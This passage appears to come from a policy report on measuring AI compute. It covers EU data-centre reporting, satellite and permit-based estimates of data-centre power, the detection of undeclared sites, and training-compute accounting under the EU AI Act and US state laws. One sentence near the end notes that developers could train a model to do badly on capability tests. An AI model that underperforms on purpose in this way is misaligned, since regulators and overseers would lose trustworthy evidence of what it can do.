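The July draft also moves the measurement of IT energy to the server racks. This should raise reported PUE, because power lost between the old meter and the racks would no longer count as IT energy. If that loss is 2%, measured IT energy falls from 100 to 98 gigawatt-hours and the PUE rises from 1.16 to 1.18. Linklaters, however, expects the change to improve PUE values, which would mean lower figures. The new figure would be more accurate, but it wouldn't be comparable with the site's earlier reports.

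Checks on the figures remain light. According to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, national governments get time to check submissions before the database issues labels. If a government hasn't confirmed by 15 August that a site's submission is complete, the site can keep its old label until the end of the year at the latest. Under the July draft, the Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and consider partial auditing and indicators of IT performance. The EU has no firm plan to collect better data on AI servers through this scheme before then.

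### The American proposals

In the United States, energy statisticians and export-control officials have approached data centres separately. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys commercial buildings every few years, but it covers only a sample, so the survey can't give a regulator a complete list of sites. The agency has also piloted surveys of data centres.

The agency's attempt to survey cryptocurrency miners, who also run large halls of computers, failed for procedural reasons. In January 2024 it used emergency powers to require commercial miners to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public comment. The agency dropped the survey within weeks and agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

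The cluster-reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was much closer to what an AI regulator needs, because it was based on computing speed. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have applied it to clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) and networks faster than 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have reported every quarter on clusters they had or planned to acquire within six months, then answered the department's questions within 30 days. The rule also covered large training runs.

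A theoretical peak is easy to report because a company can calculate it from just the number of chips of each model and their listed speeds. The network condition is harder to apply. A company with two groups of 60,000 H100s would be over the threshold if a fast enough link joined them and under it if not. Both arrangements would have the same number of chips and might use the same amount of power, so an inspector would have to examine the network to tell them apart. The company could also upgrade the link later.

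With the order revoked, the department never finalised the rule, so there are no American filings under it to compare with the European ones.

### What an AI form would need

A form for AI capacity could keep several fields from European reporting, including location, IT power and metered energy, but it would need different information about the hardware and who controls it.

| Subject | European energy form | Form for AI capacity |
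|---|---|---|
| Power | installed or rated IT power | both figures, with the part serving AI chips shown separately |
| Hardware | benchmark scores for servers | number of AI chips of each model |
| Responsibility | owner and operator of the site | also the owners of the chips and their largest users |
| Network | data traffic in and out | which chips share a fast connection |
| Use | energy over a year | energy and chip-hours by month |
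| Timing | once a year, looking back | every quarter, with planned additions |
| Evidence | records of meters | also serial numbers and purchase records |

Monthly figures matter because a short burst of work and a steady load can produce the same yearly energy total. If the 100,000-chip cluster drew its full 128 megawatts for 90 days, it would use about 275 gigawatt-hours. It would use roughly the same amount if it ran at a quarter of that power all year. The first pattern might be a training run and the second a service answering users, though even monthly energy figures wouldn't prove which it was.

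The form would also be more useful if landlords and chip owners filed separately, because officials could then compare their figures. If a landlord reported 128 megawatts of IT power and its only tenant reported 60,000 H100s, those chips and their servers would account for about 77 megawatts. The other 51 megawatts could power 40,000 more chips, but they could also power storage and ordinary servers. Some racks might also be empty if the landlord had reported the rated load rather than the installed load, so the form should require both.

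## Can data-centre capacity be measured without the operator's help?

Outsiders can usually estimate the electrical capacity of a large AI data centre to within a factor of 1.4. They are much less certain how fast its chips can compute, and they miss many smaller sites. A regulator could still use such estimates to check operators' reports, or to find a large site whose operator never filed one.

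Epoch AI also keeps a public database of 96 AI data centres, which have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. The database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 megawatts when complete. It includes unfinished sites if construction has started and completion looks likely.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

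The first step is to find the site. Leads come from company announcements, local news, social media and other databases, and often give only a town or county. Epoch AI reports that its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site they found by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, they also came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

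From above, an AI data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or finer also show the fans on each cooling unit.

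Permits add details that satellite images cannot show. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but increasingly falls short of it at the largest AI sites. Companies also disclose some figures themselves. For example, Crusoe published the power capacity and number of GPUs at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

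When nobody has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch AI works from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI predicts the capacity of each cooling unit from visible features, such as the number and width of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a ratio of capacities, whereas European operators report a ratio of yearly energy totals. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

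One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the calculation at its best. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and the model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to about 4.4 kilowatts of cooling:

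144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. Cooling capacity should fall between a site's IT power and its facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building could therefore support about 175 to 210 megawatts of computing equipment, provided none of the towers is a spare.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI can compare its model with a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was nearly perfect in both. Where it has another reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results are between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit these reference figures, which partly explains the agreement. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction. Overall, Epoch AI judges that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within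 a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which would put about 19 of the 96 sites outside that range.

Combining several sources gives a better figure, as it did at Abilene. Epoch AI had six estimates of the facility power of each building there, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. It chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy, and the others ranged from 139 (5% lower) to 190 (29% higher). However, several reports may amount to a single source if the developer and its suppliers all repeat one planning number.

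Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they might have missed a smaller error.

Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) repeated the figure in November but ranked the site second, behind New Carlisle, the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic, which it put at about 1,037 megawatts. If these figures are off by a factor of up to 1.4, Colossus 2 could have anywhere from 676 to 1,324 megawatts and New Carlisle from 741 to 1,452. Both are clearly enormous, but the evidence doesn't firmly establish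 which is larger.

The same error would make it hard to enforce a threshold using outside estimates alone. If a duty applied above 100 megawatts, any estimate between 71 and 140 would leave it unclear whether the site was covered, and one estimate in five would have a larger error than that range allows for. A regulator could more safely use such an estimate to challenge an operator's declaration. If an operator declared 60 megawatts for a site that an outside estimate put at 150, the 2.5-fold gap would give an inspector good reason to visit.

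An agency would also need a procedure that a company could examine and dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis sells its own model to companies and doesn't make it public.

### From megawatts to computing speed

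To convert power into computing speed, divide by PUE to get the IT power, divide that by the power needed for each chip, and multiply by the chip's peak speed:

peak speed = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ power per chip × peak FLOP/s per chip

The power per chip must include the chip's share of the power used by the server and by other equipment such as storage and networking. An H100 accounts for an eighth of a 10.2-kilowatt server, or 1.275 kilowatts, and Epoch AI adds 14% for the other equipment. For Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 system, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chip alone by 1.74 to cover both the server and the other equipment. Nvidia specifies a maximum power of about 1.2 kilowatts for that chip and a peak of about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second.

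For a site with 100 megawatts of facility power and a PUE of 1.2, the results are:

| Step | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 83.3 MW | 83.3 MW |
| Power per chip, with its share of other equipment | 1.45 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Number of chips | 57,300 | 39,900 |
| Peak speed per chip, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Peak speed of the site, 8-bit | 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
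| H100-equivalents | 57,300 | 100,800 |

The Blackwell site has fewer chips but 1.76 times the computing speed. Guessing the wrong chip generation would therefore cause a larger error than misjudging the site's power by a factor of 1.4.

The mistake could also change a site's legal position. In 16-bit arithmetic, which halves these speeds, the H100 site reaches about 5.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Even if its true power were 1.4 times the estimate, it would stay below 10^20 FLOP/s, the threshold in the revoked American executive order. The Blackwell site would be almost exactly at the threshold.

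Real sites differ even more than these two. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity by its estimates of IT power gives:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| H100 site in the example | 83.3 MW | 57,300 | 688 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Blackwell site in the example | 83.3 MW | 100,800 | 1,210 |
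| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,289 |

The figures for Google come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and those for Huawei from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. If Colossus 2 used only Blackwell chips, it would have about 1.14 million H100-equivalents, and Horinger would have 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing speed. A treaty that gave each country the same number of megawatts would favour the country with the more efficient chips.

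Epoch AI expects power at the Omaha site to rise by two-thirds by 2028 and computing capacity to rise four and a half times. Tracking the site by its cooling towers alone would miss most of the growth in computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that computing speed per watt has improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, a megawatt installed today provides about 2.4 times as much computing speed as one installed three years ago.

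Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips a data centre uses from its estimates of what each company bought, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and installation. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. Errors in its sales data can therefore carry over into its data-centre estimates. Reports that listed chips by model would remove most of this uncertainty.

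### What the public evidence misses

| Evidence | Most useful for | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | buildings, visible cooling and construction dates | small sites, some cooling designs, the type of work |
| Permits | planned generators and turbines | later changes, authorities that publish nothing |
| Connection requests | where developers want power | projects that never go ahead, off-grid sites |
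| Company statements | chip numbers and owners | anything the company keeps secret |
| Thermal images | whether a site is running | what it is computing |

Small sites are the largest gap in coverage. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could together hold a significant amount of compute. As of 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), using earlier Epoch AI data, put the share of chips at identified sites at 15%. Coverage appears to have grown quickly, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

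Some large buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but it has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model can't handle it. At shared sites, the tenants may be secret even when the owner is known, because cloud companies seldom disclose which customer uses which building. An estimate of a site's capacity is then little help in working out how much capacity any one AI developer controls.

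Unfinished sites cause a different problem, since data centres open in stages over months or years. Fairwater in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity of any data centre Epoch AI tracks, at 2,263 megawatts by 2028. Satellite images showed that Microsoft had paused construction of its second phase in January 2025, but permits would still have described the full plan. A register based on permits would therefore need a separate entry for what has been built, kept up to date. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

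Requests to connect to the grid are an even less reliable guide to installed capacity. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, keeps a queue of large customers that have asked for a connection, and people often quote the queue's total as a measure of coming data-centre growth. But a developer that wants one 500-megawatt campus can apply at three places and build at whichever gets power first. Its requests would add 1,500 megawatts to the total, though it would build only 500, or nothing if it failed to raise the money. A developer may also base its request on the demand it hopes to reach many years after opening.

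The connection queue can also miss real projects. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to run their own off-grid power supply. Uptime has identified more than 350 announced projects of over 100 megawatts since early 2021, and it checks their progress against the original plans. A regulator would need to check the progress of queued projects in the same way before using the queue to estimate capacity. Signed connection agreements and metered demand would be better evidence than connection requests.

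Even a finished and connected site rarely uses all its power. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance keep average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, which at Colossus 2 would be roughly 570 to 760 megawatts. An owner charged by capacity would therefore pay for computation that never took place.

Power can also go to work that has nothing to do with AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it unlikely that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. Thermal images may show that a site is in use, because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day, but a cryptocurrency mine also runs around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, more than half the total for the AI sites in Epoch AI's database. Telling a mine from an AI data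 centre requires permits, company records or a visit.

### Counting cloud regions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has worked with researchers from Oxford University Innovation to map AI compute by country more cheaply, by looking at what cloud companies offer for sale. These companies divide their services into regions, each tied to a physical location, and their websites list the types of chip customers can rent in each. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a method covering nine providers, which together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services.

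A 2023 pilot of six providers found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, 101 of them in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD members had public cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, another four had chips suitable only for running them, and the rest had neither.

Anyone can repeat the OECD's count of cloud regions from public websites, so it is easy to verify. But it records only whether a region offers a type of chip, so a region with a few hundred H100s counts the same as one with 100,000. It also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers. A government could use the count to check whether it has any cloud compute to regulate, which is useful for deciding where a law is needed. The count can't support a threshold or a national cap, because both require quantities.

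### Finding undeclared sites

An inspectorate also needs to know whether it would notice an undeclared data centre. Published estimates mostly give either the smallest data centre that outsiders can reliably find or the share of the world's chips that outsiders could locate. Neither is a tested probability of finding a particular site.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate to 10,000 H100s. They rely on a 2025 study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed the other four, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit depends on this one study and that intelligence agencies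 may be able to find smaller sites.

Recognising known data centres is also easier than searching a whole country. Suppose a program wrongly flags one ordinary building in 1,000. In a country with 100,000 large commercial and industrial buildings, inspectors would have to rule out about 100 false leads. The work grows as the minimum size falls, because there are more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

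All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out an undeclared site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger one difficult to conceal. They also use chip records to set a rough upper limit. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Without that judgement, the limit would be 4.5 million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

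The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more optimistic estimate for a scenario it calls Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to inspect each other's AI data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group concludes that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both governments would need full access to those records, which no regulator has today.

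A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a blog post from the group, quotes the underlying estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous proof. This is an 80% interval and assumes that both sides act competently. The 98.5% figure is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the group's range. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

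A small share of the world's chips can still be a large cluster. Today's stock is about 20 million H100-equivalents, and 1.4% of that would be 280,000, nearly three times the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples. Even 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A site near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect could therefore carry out a training run that the law already covers.

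Combining sources would improve the odds of finding a data centre without its operator's help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images, news reports and records from the companies that supply data centres, then inspecting suspect sites. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so their suppliers can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chipmakers. If images had a 70% chance of revealing a site and suppliers' records had a 50% chance, and the two failed independently, together they would have an 85% chance. The combined chance would probably be lower in practice, because an owner careful enough to defeat one check may well have prepared for the other.

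## How accurately can the compute of a training run be measured?

Two independent methods of estimating a training run's compute agree to within about 20% for the best-documented large run. Outsiders who have to guess some of the inputs can be wrong by a factor of two. The total can change by more than a factor of two depending on which computation is counted as training.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains two methods of measuring training compute. One is based on the chips and the other on the design of the model.

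### Working from the chips

The hardware method is the multiplication used earlier for the 100,000-chip cluster:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, makes a good test because Meta published nearly all the inputs. Its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a utilisation of 41% for the main configuration, which used 16,384 H100 chips. Meta's model card gives a total of 30.84 million chip-hours. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format that Meta used. The result is:

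30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 s × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Utilisation ranged from 38% to 43% depending on the configuration, which would put the total between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25. The estimate would be lower if the chip-hours include time lost to interruptions. Training stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of hardware faults, although Meta says that over 90% of the elapsed time still went to useful training. If a full 10% of the chip-hours were lost, the estimate would fall to about 4.1 × 10^25.

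An outsider could easily make larger mistakes with the same documents. The H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and using that figure would double the result. Treating the 54 days as the length of the whole run would give only 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too low because 30.84 million chip-hours on 16,384 chips is about 78 days.

### Working from the model

The architecture method needs no information about chips. It uses the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads:

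training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes two operations, multiplying an input by the parameter and adding the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which calculates how to improve the prediction, takes four, two to pass the error back to earlier layers and two to find the correction for that parameter. A developer that freezes some parameters skips the last two operations for them, so each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six.

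Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the technology blog post *Llama 3.1*. The formula gives:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the training budget in Meta's paper. Erben and colleagues did a more detailed count and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference they put at about 6%.

The simple formula falls short because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention adds roughly this many operations per token:

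6 × layers × width of the model × length of the text

Llama has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so for a text of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 10^11 operations per token to the 2.43 × 10^12 in the simple formula, or 4%. For a text of 131,072 tokens, it adds 67%. About 5% of Llama's training used very long texts, so the average addition is around 7%, close to the gap that Erben and colleagues found. The simple formula would be much less accurate for a model trained mainly on long documents.

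Even the detailed count depends on whether it includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model ignores. Nvidia's benchmark for the same model probably includes them. It counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a text of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than the simple formula gives, rather than 4% more.

Counting only the active parameters in the formula matters far more. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its compute is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times too much, and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

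The formula can also leave out most of the computation if a model generates its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, learned by playing against itself and searching many possible continuations before each move. The JRC study estimates that choosing a move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would therefore miss more than 99% of the compute. Language models now learn similarly when they attempt a problem many times and train on the results, so a developer has to count the attempts separately.

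### How far apart the methods can be

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, which suggests that a few pairs were more than a factor of two apart. A factor of two is therefore not a firm limit, although earlier Epoch AI work that they cite found that the methods differ by at most that much, even when researchers have to guess some inputs.

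Utilisation is probably the hardest input to guess. The JRC study gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Even an outsider who knew the exact chips and training time, and chose the best middle value from that range, could overestimate or underestimate the compute by a factor of 1.7. The developer can calculate utilisation from its logs.

Logs can also be misread, because utilisation has more than one definition. Meta's figure counts only the operations the model needs, while a chip's own activity record also includes repeated work. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results in the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, each parameter takes eight operations per token instead of six, a third more. A regulator comparing two developers would need to know which definition each used.

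Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean. If the two differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within 18% of each. But in the study's annex they recommend the harmonic mean instead, and the choice could determine whether a run crosses a threshold. For example, if the estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is about 1.006 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold, while the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, just below it. Averaging also hides the gap between the estimates. A large gap usually means that one of them omits something, and it would be better to find the omission than to average the two.

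### What the EU counts as training

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

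| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| pre-training and fine-tuning | tests of the finished model |
| generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| training models whose parameters go into the final one | training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another |
| other compute that directly updates the model's parameters | training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers |
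| | failed experiments whose results the developer discards |
| | recomputing intermediate results to save memory |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates for training. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten.

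This rule can move a model across the threshold. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Half a trillion of those tokens are synthetic and come from a larger model with 250 billion parameters. The developer kept one sample in ten, so the larger model generated 5 trillion tokens. Generating text needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter for each token:

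2 × 250 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12 = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

If the developer had originally trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens, that training would have taken another 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The total then depends on the definition:

| What the law counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| training the final model only | 8.4 × 10^24 | no |
| also generating the samples it kept | 8.65 × 10^24 | no |
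| also generating the samples it discarded (the Commission's rule) | 1.09 × 10^25 | yes |
| also training the larger model | 3.34 × 10^25 | yes |

The highest total is four times the lowest, even though every calculation is exact. If the developer had kept one sample in 100, the Commission's total would also have been 3.34 × 10^25, for the same amount of training data. If the developer had published the synthetic data, the total would have been 8.4 × 10^24. A developer near the threshold could therefore avoid the duty by publishing a dataset, which might benefit the public but wouldn't make the model less capable.

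Erben and colleagues advised the Commission not to count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They argue that such data resembles any other dataset, since a developer can store it and use it to train many models. Auditors would also find it difficult to tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic or which model produced them. A developer that buys private synthetic data may not know how many samples the seller discarded. The Commission had less freedom than its advisers, because the introduction to the AI Act names synthetic data generation as part of training compute.

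The two also differ on combined models. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, the total would be at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25 FLOP. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

The guidelines count operations in all number formats equally. This simplifies the accounting, and the JRC study says that precision makes little difference to capability when the number of operations is the same. But some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. For one such design, the study suggests reducing the 6 in the formula to 0.16, a figure it derives from energy savings rather than a count of operations. A developer that used it would report about 38 times less compute than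 one that counted every operation equally, so the Commission would need to decide how to count these operations before such models became common.

The developer may use either method, or another one. Its estimate must, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions and uncertainties. Unlike Europe's carbon rules, the guidelines don't require 95% confidence or set a stricter error limit for larger developers. Meta's figures suggest that a developer with good logs could meet a tighter limit for an ordinary pre-training run. The 30% margin makes more sense for estimates made before training, or for work such as synthetic data generation, where records may be poor.

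### Which laws use the figure

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the model, whatever the size of the company. American state laws set a threshold ten times higher and also consider the developer's revenue.

| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | What developers must report | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | above 10^25 FLOP | none | the compute estimate and how they made it, to the Commission | in force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
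| California's SB 53 | above 10^26 operations | above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | above 10^26 operations | above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | serious safety incidents, within 72 hours | takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also uses a training-compute threshold.

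In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, the developer should estimate training compute before the main pre-training run begins, so the first report will often be a forecast. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know whether a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the run starts. The developer reports the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes its method.

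A developer whose forecast is below the threshold has to keep counting compute, because the Commission treats all later work by the same developer as part of the same model, even after release. A model that took 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train could cross the threshold a year later if the developer used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it.

In the EU, training compute determines whether a model is classified as posing systemic risk in most cases, but not all. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk, but must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

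California uses compute to decide which developers its law covers but doesn't require them to report the total. The law counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its attempts, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. A model ten times the size of the one in the example would use 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP in its own training, or 1.09 × 10^26 if synthetic data is included, so it could be exempt under one reading and covered under another. California's threshold includes integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which closes a possible loophole for models that use simpler arithmetic.

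The revenue test makes the heavier duties easier to enforce. Companies already keep audited accounts, so officials can rule out small developers without examining their training logs. But a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train a very large model and still escape the heavier duties.

### Does training compute measure the right thing?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that even a perfect count of compute would be a poor guide to risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that data quality and training methods can matter as much as the amount of computation. She also objects that governments never gave a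 clear scientific reason for choosing thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26.

Later developments have strengthened her case. Developers once got most of a model's abilities from pre-training. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that reasons through problems step by step, training after pre-training used roughly 20% of the total compute, mostly to improve its reasoning. The JRC study says this extra compute had a disproportionately large effect. DeepSeek was the only developer of such models to have disclosed details of its training methods or how it divided its compute, so it is hard to say how typical that share is.

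A law can include this later training in the total, as the EU and California do, but the total wouldn't show how much compute went to each kind of training. If reasoning training adds more capability per unit of compute than pre-training does, two models with the same total could have very different capabilities.

Compute used after release is a harder problem. A model can often give better answers by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by making many attempts and selecting the best. This takes more compute each time someone uses the model, but no extra compute in training. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training threshold could become as powerful as one above it in this way. An older model may stop improving well before the extra compute runs out, and Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times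 its normal amount. But he also shows results for a newer system that kept improving as its compute rose 10,000-fold.

Adding this later compute to the training total wouldn't solve the problem. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it used 10,000 times as much compute per answer, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP, it would have to give 5 million answers to reach 10^25 FLOP, but a single one might already show a dangerous ability. A weak model would also eventually cross the threshold if enough people used it. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for systems that use a lot of compute when they run, but he recognises that a developer's duties would then depend on how people use the model.

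Erben and colleagues reply that compute thresholds apply to developers, so computation by later users doesn't count toward them. This keeps the definition simple, but it doesn't answer the objection that a model's risk may depend on how much compute its users can afford.

Their other replies to Hooker are stronger. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that used little compute, so the threshold doesn't have to catch every case. A regulator can also measure training compute before a model exists, but can't test the model's abilities until afterward, and developers could train a model to do badly on such tests.

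Compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks better than it predicts any particular skill. This is a problem for regulators, who may be most worried about one skill, such as helping someone make a weapon. One study cited by the JRC raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the model's original training compute. Earlier models had needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. But small models seem to be less flexible, and a 2025 study found that reasoning improved across a wider range of tests only above roughly 1.6 billion parameters.

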